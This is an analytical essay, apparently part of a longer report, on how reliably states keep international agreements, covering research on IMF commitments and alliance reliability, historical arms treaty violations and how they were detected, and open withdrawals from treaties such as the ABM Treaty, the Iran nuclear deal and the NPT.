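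von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries that signed were different to begin with. The Fund usually urged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Starting about four years before they signed, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. In those four years they already behaved like countries that had signed, once she allowed for economic conditions. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. If mostly sick people take it, a simple comparison of their health with everyone else's cannot show whether it works.

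Economic data can account for some differences between signatories and non-signatories, but not for a government's private commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore jointly estimated equations for the decision to sign, restrictions among signatories, and restrictions among non-signatories, allowing unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restrictions. Among signatories, she found that the unmeasured influences that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. After she accounted for this, Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

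Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract mainly governments that mean to comply and also give them a further reason to do so when compliance becomes unexpectedly difficult. Changes that countries made before signing might also be an effect of the treaty, if they made them in order to join. Simmons and Hopkins also found that most of the gap between the two estimates came from modeling choices unrelated to selection, especially how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction.

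For their own estimate, they matched 42 to 47 signatories with non-signatories that had looked almost the same over the previous four years. In the year after signing, the signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, though the uncertainty range was wide, from about 4 to 43 points. Matching also works only if the researchers have measured everything that matters, which was von Stein's original complaint.

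More than a decade later, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same data in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using a method that allows for unmeasured influences but makes fewer assumptions about their form. They concluded that both sides had been partly right. Among countries that had signed, Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points on average, much less than Simmons had found, but the effect lasted at least ten years. They estimated that countries that had not signed would have had to change their behaviour nearly twice as much, as one would expect if the more willing countries sign first.

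There is fairly good evidence that a legal promise can change what a government does, but the effect is uncertain in size and probably modest. The result is harder to apply to arms control, because a weapons programme is much easier to hide than a block on payments.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked a similar question about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They tried to account for the possibility that the states that joined had never wanted nuclear weapons, and still found that members were less likely to pursue them. Their finding is more relevant to rivals negotiating over weapons than a study of currency rules is. But it depends on how well researchers can measure what a state wanted before it joined, and they can count only the weapons programmes that have come to light.

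### How often do allies keep their word?

Alliances make it easier to count the times when a promise was hard to keep. When an ally is attacked, a country that promised to defend it must either fight or find a reason not to. Even so, researchers have reached very different estimates of how often countries keep these promises.

In one of the first studies, Alan Sabrosky found that states honoured only 27 percent of their alliances when war came, according to Storm's review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023). Sabrosky's data covered 1816 to 1965, and he counted an alliance as honoured only if the state joined its ally's war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell pointed out in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many alliance treaties do not require that. Some apply only against a named enemy or in a particular region, and others oblige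 the parties only to consult each other or stay neutral.

A comparison of what states did with what each treaty required found that states honoured 74.5 percent of their alliances between 1816 and 1945. Most of the difference between this result and the claim that allies usually desert therefore seems to come from reading the treaties more carefully.

The estimated rate fell again, to 50 percent overall, when Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*. They found a sharp difference between the years before and after 1945. Storm reports their figure for defence pacts alone as 41 percent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members,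 but traces that result to a small number of closely related cases. With so few independent cases, it would be risky to conclude that modern states have become less trustworthy.

Storm noticed that, in the data behind the 50 percent figure, the United States had not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945. Yet most of its alliances have lasted, and many countries still base their defence plans on them. The record looks this poor partly because the data count an alliance as fulfilled only if the ally goes to war. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, for example, the United States gave Taiwan military support without joining the fighting, and a yes-or-no measure leaves out that kind of help. Whether a state has kept its commitment also depends on the terms of the treaty. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, the Southeast Asian alliance to which Pakistan belonged did not oblige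 the United States to defend it, because the United States had limited its promise to cases of communist aggression. But the United States also had a separate agreement with Pakistan, so a researcher who looks at only one treaty can reach the wrong conclusion.

The alliance rates also leave out attacks that alliances deterred. An enemy that expects an ally to fight will often decide not to attack, so the most reliable alliances may never enter the data. Attacks are more likely when the enemy expects the ally to stay out, so the rates make alliances look less reliable than they are. Compliance with other agreements looks more impressive than it is because of the choice of easy treaties.

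A rival should also be careful about explaining the rates by a country's type of government. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, attributes reliability to a country's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out. If that is right, a country that stood by its allies for decades may behave differently once its situation changes.

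### Would anyone have noticed a breach?

A compliance rate also depends on what outsiders can see. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four groups by how much oversight they provide, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In the group with the most oversight, an independent body can check what states report. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements, had no oversight at all.

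By one count, states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

Wan and colleagues called the lack of oversight a political choice. It may sometimes be a reasonable one, since two governments that set up a hotline can tell without inspectors whether it works. Their count also weights minor and major agreements equally and came out of a two-day research event, so it is best read as a rough survey. Still, the count matters to anyone quoting a compliance rate, because many of the agreements behind such a rate may have had no inspectors looking for breaches.

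A high compliance rate can support the claim that states usually keep the kinds of agreements they choose to make. That helps a government considering another agreement of the same kind, but it can badly mislead a government considering a more demanding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has signed 100 agreements. It kept 89 of the 90 that required little of it, and six of the ten that required it to give up something it badly wanted. Its overall rate is 95 percent, but a rival offering it another demanding treaty should expect a rate closer to 60 percent. Even that figure is rough, because ten cases are few and the state presumably signed the demanding treaties it thought it was most likely to keep.

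The rival may learn more from what the state is willing to accept to join. Von Stein suggested that a treaty can be informative if its requirements for joining are demanding enough to deter governments that do not mean to comply. A state that scraps weapons or opens its bases to inspectors before it gets anything in return gives better evidence of its intentions than one that merely signs. But its reasons for joining may not last, and von Stein found that once the conditions that had led a country to sign changed, the legal promise did little to keep it complying.

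## What have states done in secret while bound by arms treaties?

Several states have secretly broken arms treaties while publicly promising to keep them. Most of these violations lasted years, and outsiders often learned of them only through an accident, a defector or a war.

### Overweight warships

In the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end an expensive race to build battleships. They limited the total size of their fleets and set a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship and 10,000 tons for a cruiser. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, an aircraft carrier could displace 27,000 tons, but each country could also convert two existing hulls of larger warships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited smaller warships as well. Neither treaty provided for inspections, so each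 government declared the weight of its own ships.

Several governments understated the tonnage of their warships. Downs and colleagues cited historical studies that put the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga, officially 33,000 tons each, at nearly 36,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, but it covered rebuilding existing ships, and these two were still unfinished. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were each about 20 percent heavier than announced. One of the studies, by Robert Kaufman, concluded that Japan "broke the rules seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely" and that the United States failed to detect most of its violations. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, found that American intelligence judged Japan's industry and strategic position accurately but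 misjudged its military technology.

The British found out about the Gorizia by accident. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, an aviation fuel explosion damaged the ship off Spain in August 1936, and it put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard workers could easily tell that it was too heavy and had too much armour, and told their superiors. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with Italy. France, by contrast, exceeded its limit openly. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, France went another 35,000 tons over in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired, and dismissed British objections.

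Downs and colleagues also counted the Japanese battleship Yamato, which carried 18-inch guns and was nearly twice as heavy as Japan had announced. But Japan had given notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and its obligations under both treaties ended on the last day of 1936. Japan kept the ship's size secret, but no treaty limited it by the time construction began in November 1937. Some details leaked anyway. A March 1937 newspaper story, reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937), mentioned persistent reports in Washington that Japan was planning one or two 45,000-ton ships with 18-inch guns. The reports had the correct gun size but understated the weight by nearly 20,000 tons.

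The blog Naval Gazing (2019) called it unfair to dismiss the naval treaties as ineffective, even though cheating was extensive. The five powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships, which their rivals could count. They cheated mainly on weight, which nobody outside the shipyard could measure. An extra 2,000 tons improved a cruiser, but it mattered much less than another fleet of battleships would have.

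### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, but by the time the convention took effect in 1975, it was already expanding its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

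In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant, and in its first report on Soviet compliance, in 1984, it accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed.

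*Great strategic debate*, an article in *Foreign Policy* from the early 1980s, had argued that nobody gained a significant advantage by cheating on this convention or on two nuclear agreements. Pasechnik's account made that claim look too confident, because the Soviet Union had acquired large quantities of weapons that the United States had renounced in 1969. Their usefulness was never tested in war, however.

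Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, and in 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit some of its sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The U.S. State Department concluded in 2025 that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and was still violating the convention. It pointed to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons, and noted that Russia keeps reporting "nothing new to declare" in the yearly statements that parties exchange. This is good evidence that Russia is hiding something. But a laboratory that works on vaccines and protective equipment may need similar renovations, and the published report does not show that anyone at the institute is making weapons.

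American judgments of this programme have also changed more than the known facts. According to Ford's review of US compliance reports from 1984 to 2020, officials wrote in 2005 that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010, they saw no sign that Russia's current research was inconsistent with the convention, but could not tell whether Russia had dealt with what it inherited. They may have had secret reasons for each change. Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports whether Russia changed its conduct or American officials changed their standard of proof.

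### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Large early-warning radars can also help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new ones only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983, American satellites photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. Work had begun about four years earlier. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

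The Soviet Union later let a congressional delegation and US government experts visit sites connected with the ABM violations. Ford recounts that Washington also told Moscow it would sign no new agreement on strategic or space weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar was "a clear violation" and promised to eliminate it. Dismantling had begun by 1991.

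Ford presents this as a success for American pressure. The pressure probably helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations and a treaty cutting strategic weapons, and the same demand had achieved little before he came to power. Soviet accounts that became public later suggest that planners chose the inland site, which broke a central rule of the treaty, largely because it was cheaper than building on frozen ground in the far north. Many Americans had feared that the violation was a first step towards a nationwide missile defence.

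### Iraq and Libya

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material that Iraq had declared. During the 1980s, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council forced it to accept far more intrusive inspections. A defector described huge magnets for separating uranium. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The IAEA formally found Iraq in breach the next month and then destroyed or removed what remained of the programme. The IAEA's failure to notice the programme earlier was a main reason for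 the Additional Protocol of 1997.

Iraq's past cheating and its continued obstruction of inspectors later misled its accusers and made their charges easy to believe. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country afterwards and concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group found some old munitions but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

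Libya joined the NPT in 1975. It began undeclared nuclear work in the early 1980s, and from the late 1990s it bought parts for uranium centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which also sold it drawings of a nuclear weapon. Routine inspections revealed none of this, but American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi was already negotiating secretly with Washington and London, partly to escape sanctions, and that December Libya announced it would give up the programme. The IAEA found Libya in breach in 2004 but praised its cooperation.

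A third case, in Syria, is still open. Syria had also joined the NPT when Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in 2007. The State Department's 2025 report cites the IAEA's finding that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency also found particles of processed uranium there. In June 2024, Syria let inspectors take samples at two of three other sites that may have been linked to the building. The United States continued to count Syria as a violator after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, because a new government inherits the state's obligation.

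### Nerve agents in Russia and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to declare all their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, the largest stockpile in the world, and the OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.

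But Soviet chemists had also developed a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, made this public in the early 1990s. According to Ford, the State Department mentioned his claims in its 1993 report but said it lacked the information to judge them. In 2003 and 2005, the department found that Russia had left weapons and production sites out of its declarations. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He survived, but a British woman later died after touching the poison.

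Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. The next year, OPCW members added Novichoks to the convention's list of controlled chemicals. In February 2026, after a European finding that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning in prison, Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington advocacy group, called for OPCW inspections of suspect Russian sites. The convention lets any member demand such an inspection at short notice, but none did in its first 25 years.

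Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to respond with force. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission shipped the most dangerous ones out of the country by the following June. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. International investigators later blamed Assad's government for several chemical attacks, including one with sarin in 2017, and members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell, the OPCW estimated that it might need to examine more than 100 sites.

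Russia and Syria both destroyed the chemical weapons they had declared and apparently kept some that they had not. These cases don't show that most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do the same. In 2022, the United States accused four of the 193 members (Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria) of failing to uphold it, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022). Detecting hidden stocks also takes money. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

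### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it let each side inspect the other's sites until 2001. By 2004, according to Ford, Russia was openly looking for a way to end or change the treaty. It had probably begun secretly developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s.

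US officials dated the first flight tests of the 9M729 missile to 2008. In 2018, the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had disguised them. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a range the treaty banned.

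The American compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 mentioned no problems with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States privately raised concerns with Russia about its 9M729 cruise missile in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the charge, then put the missile into full production and deployed it with several battalions. The United States declared Russia in material breach in late 2018 and suspended its own obligations in February 2019. Russia also suspended the treaty, and the United States withdrew that August.

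Shortly before the treaty ended, Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. Its main accusation against the United States was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary equipment and software. The Federation of American Scientists judged that Russia had probably violated the treaty and that the United States probably had not. But it opposed the American withdrawal, because leaving freed Russia to deploy more such missiles and did nothing to bring it back into compliance. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. The test used a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, which made Russia's complaint more plausible but did not prove that the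 launchers in Romania had violated the treaty.

Neither side persuaded the other, and no inspectors were left to settle the dispute. In 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country.

### The limits Moscow kept

During the same decades, Moscow largely kept its agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. Under SALT I, it dismantled old missile launchers as it brought new submarines into service. In 1976 it fell behind, told the Americans that it still had 41 launchers to dismantle, and finished the work a few months later. Ford found that Russia consistently complied with the 1991 START treaty, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and, up to the time he wrote, New START. In the 1980s, however, American officials accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II, which the United States had signed but never ratified.

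New START held for years after the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty and after Russia seized Crimea. In 2018, a US official told the Senate that the treaty gave the United States 18 on-site inspections a year and regular data on Russian forces. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russia stopped exchanging data when it suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep observing the treaty's limits.

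So one government kept some of its treaties with a rival while breaking others. The Federation of American Scientists made this point in 2020, when the Trump administration was citing Russian violations of other agreements as a reason to doubt New START. Russia had good reason to keep New START, because it limited American weapons too. Secretly building a few dozen extra warheads would have gained Russia little, since each side already had far more than enough to destroy the other, and the United States could have added warheads to its own missiles fairly quickly.

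### Does hostility lead to cheating?

Ford argues that Moscow cheats when it sees itself as an adversary of the United States. American officials listed nine kinds of Soviet violation in 1985. As the Cold War wound down, they reported a more cooperative attitude, the admission about Krasnoyarsk, and new inspections. The list grew again from the mid-2000s, as relations worsened, and came to include the new missile, the Novichok attack, and restrictions on surveillance flights that the Open Skies Treaty was supposed to guarantee. Ford concluded that Russia treats many of its obligations as "mere options" when arms control is most necessary.

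The pattern fits some cases well, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is a serious exception. The Soviet Union expanded it in the early 1970s, during détente, and continued it through the thaw under Gorbachev. Doubts about Russia's declarations of chemical weapons also go back to the relatively friendly 1990s, but New START survived some of the worst years of hostility since the Cold War.

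Governments often discover a violation long after it starts, so the years with the most accusations may not be the years with the most cheating. The United States accused Russia over the 9M729 missile in 2014, the year of the Crimean crisis, but said the tests had begun six years earlier, and Russia had probably decided to build the missile before that. Ford's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that hostility makes a state less willing to admit or repair a violation. Shevardnadze admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation when Moscow wanted better relations, while Vladimir Putin's government never admitted that the missile was one.

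### How reliable are the accusers?

Most of this history relies on American findings, and some of those have been wrong. During the 1980s, officials suspected that the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons larger than the agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Ford acknowledges that joint experiments later showed it had not been cheating. The 1984 report made one accusation that Yeltsin later confirmed, but its charge that Moscow had supplied toxins for use as weapons was probably false. That charge rested largely on "yellow rain" that refugees had seen falling in Southeast Asia. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that samples of it consisted mostly of bee droppings. Many scientists rejected the charge, though the US government never withdrew it.

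The United States also assesses its own compliance, and it nearly always finds that it complied. In the 2025 edition of its compliance report, the State Department says that when other countries formally raise a legitimate concern, Washington reviews the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". That wording leaves little room for a different result. The department also says that the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, but doesn't mention that the final deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention was April 2012. Russia missed that deadline too, by five years. The American delay was a serious lapse, but not a secret violation. The United States announced it in advance, inspectors watched the destruction, and the other members agreed to let the work continue.

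In 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. US officials said the purpose was defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts disagreed, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and they saw no exception for research. If American inspectors had found a similar device in a Russian laboratory, the US government would probably have called it a violation.

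Russia makes many accusations of its own. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union complained that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the ABM Treaty. In 2021, the Russian foreign ministry said that the State Department's newly published findings lacked evidence and concealed American violations, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). In June 2026, a Russian general said that documents released by the US director of national intelligence proved that Ukraine had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Feshchuk's report for Russian state television, *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. Russia had already asked the UN Security Council in 2022 to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it and most of the Council abstained.

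The Federation of American Scientists has criticised the American reports in more detail. In the 2020 edition, officials asserted that Russia had conducted nuclear experiments with a small explosive yield, but wrote that they did not know how many, "if any", it had conducted in 2019. They put the evidence in a classified annex. They spent more than three pages on Russia's failure to fully keep its informal pledges from 1991 and 1992 to eliminate short-range nuclear weapons, and mentioned only in passing that it had kept most of those pledges. They did not mention that the United States was planning a sea-launched nuclear missile that would break its own pledge.

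Governments also use these findings to justify what they want to do next. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that DiNanno, the under secretary of state, had cited Russian and Chinese nuclear tests as grounds for the United States to resume its own. Such a motive doesn't make a charge false, but outsiders should give more weight to findings that international inspectors have supported or the accused state has later admitted, such as those about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet biological programme and Iraq before 1991. The case on the 9M729 is fairly strong because NATO governments accepted it, but the public still can't check much of the evidence.

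### Which treaties did states keep, and what is missing?

States have kept to arms limits best when rivals could see the weapons being limited. The United States could count Soviet missile silos and submarines by satellite, so Moscow had little chance of hiding a large violation of SALT I, even without inspectors. Germ weapons are harder to monitor this way because a laboratory that makes them looks much like a vaccine laboratory from above.

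Inspectors helped where they had access. Iraq, Libya and Russia all cheated under treaties with inspectors, but the inspectors mostly visited places that the states had declared. Russia apparently began developing its banned missile a few years after INF inspections ended. Inspections might not have stopped it, because Russia also had a stronger military reason to want the missile by then, since its neighbours, including China, were free to build missiles of that range.

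The other side's ability to respond may matter too. If Russia had exceeded the strategic limits, the United States could have done the same. But the United States had given up biological weapons before the 1972 convention and was not going to resume making them, so the Soviet Union risked much less by cheating. Strategic arms treaties had most of these advantages at once, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered most.

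The table gives rough estimates of how long seven violations lasted before others had solid evidence of them.

| Violation | Years before solid evidence | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 4 | Satellite photographs |
| Weight of the Gorizia | 5 | Accident and repairs in a British port |
| 9M729 missile | 5, from the first flight test | Intelligence |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | 10 | Defeat in war, inspections and a defector |
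| Soviet biological programme | 14 | Defector |
| Libyan nuclear programme | 20 | Intelligence on its supplier |
| Russian Novichok agents | 21 | Their use in an attack |

The median delay is ten years, but the true median is probably longer because the table omits any violation that is still secret, even one that began 15 years ago. Chance also played a large part in these discoveries. If the fuel on the Gorizia had not exploded, or Pasechnik had not defected, Italy and the Soviet Union would have looked more trustworthy for longer.

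The gaps in the evidence probably differ between countries. American intelligence agencies produced much of it, and they spend more effort watching adversaries than allies. Iraq's files became available because it lost a war, and the Soviet Union's because it collapsed. A state that has avoided defeat and collapse, and whose scientists cannot easily leave or speak to journalists, may appear to have kept its treaties better than it did.

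## What happens when states leave arms treaties openly?

A state that leaves a treaty openly usually tells the other parties months in advance, so they don't have to wait for a defector or an accident to find out. But leaving can damage confidence as much as a violation does. A government accepts limits because it expects the other side's restraint to last. If the other side may leave whenever its interests or leaders change, even a perfect record of compliance is weak evidence of how it will act over the next ten years.

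Suppose, with invented numbers, that each change of government brings a one-in-four chance that the new leaders will leave a treaty. The treaty then has about a 42 percent chance (0.75³) of surviving three changes of government, even if nobody cheats. A rival that would need a decade to rebuild what it destroys has to consider this risk before it signs.

### Why do treaties have exit clauses?

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argued that exit clauses can make cooperation easier. No government can foresee every shock that might follow a treaty. If it can leave easily when the agreement turns out badly, it is more likely to ratify, and it may accept deeper limits than it would without an exit. Helfer cited work by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and others, who think that states design treaties to serve their goals and build in flexibility because the future is uncertain. On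 this view, notice periods and similar conditions make it harder to use an exit clause opportunistically. The history of the NPT fits the argument, since American negotiators said the Senate would not ratify the treaty without a right to leave.

Once a treaty is in force, a state may leave as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to leave to win concessions. Partners who fear this will commit less to the agreement, and in arms control they may keep spare warheads or factories as insurance. But if negotiators make leaving too difficult, some states will refuse to join and others may cheat when the pressure grows.

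Helfer also criticised scholars who treat leaving a treaty and cheating on it as the same thing. A state that leaves is following the treaty's own rules, often when it could have cheated without anyone noticing. Other states may conclude that it will also follow the rules of its next treaty. He expected withdrawal to do little harm to the reputation of a state that seldom leaves treaties and can point to changed circumstances, but he thought repeated withdrawals would damage a state's reputation about as much as a record of violations.

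He saw almost no difference between leaving a treaty and breaking it when a state leaves after its partners have done their part but before it has done its own. Many investment treaties guard against this by protecting existing investments for ten years after the treaty ends. The NPT has no such protection. A country can build a civilian nuclear industry with foreign help, give three months' notice, and then use the industry to make weapons, so its neighbours get little reassurance from its leaving openly.

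### How common is treaty exit?

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. But the withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent. Some withdrawals were also routine, as when a country drops an old labour convention because it has joined the new version.

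In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used a narrower definition of exit, counting only cases in which one state left while others remained bound. He found 572 between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications, or less than one exit per hundred ratifications. He also found that leaving measurably reduces later cooperation.

These figures are a poor guide to arms control. Both counts leave out bilateral treaties, such as the ABM and INF treaties, which end when one party leaves. Helfer noted that withdrawals from bilateral treaties are much more numerous. Neither count shows how often states leave arms treaties in particular, so the individual cases are more useful.

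### Leaving a partner that was complying

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. In its note, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and groups as the "extraordinary events" justifying withdrawal, and did not accuse Russia of a violation. Bush wanted defences against a small attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran, which the treaty did not allow.

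President Vladimir Putin called the American decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, he and President George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty on nuclear reductions. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force.

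The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have had larger consequences later. In 2018, Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and blamed the withdrawal. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said such weapons were meant to counter US missile defences. Russia might have built some of them anyway, and a government that wants new weapons has an obvious reason to blame its rival. Still, Russia had agreed to limit its missiles while the treaty limited the defences against them. The United States broke no rule by leaving, but when its interests changed, it ended the limits on defences that had been part of that bargain.

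The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal did more immediate damage. In the 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, and accept closer inspection. In return, the six powers lifted sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, so no legislature had to ratify it and it had no withdrawal clause like the NPT's. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

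President Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He complained that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its armed allies abroad. Iran's president said the exit had destroyed mutual trust. According to Schmidt, the other parties expressed disappointment and confirmed they would stay. Countries outside the deal reacted more mildly. Australia's prime minister, for example, regretted the decision but pointed out that Trump had long promised it.

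Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and by April it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The Biden administration offered to return to the deal if Iran resumed compliance, but the talks failed.

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 12 June, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, which are separate from the 2015 deal. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In late August, Britain, France and Germany began a 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions, which came back into force in late September.

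Iran's major breaches of the enrichment limits came after the United States left the nuclear deal. Nobody can know what Iran would have done if the United States had stayed, and some of the limits would eventually have expired. But an Iranian negotiator could reasonably conclude that keeping an agreement with the United States brings benefits only until the next president takes office.

### Leaving after breaking the treaty

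North Korea first gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

That bargain collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately. It blamed American hostility and argued that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. Many governments doubted that the days served in 1993 still counted, and the NPT's members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member.

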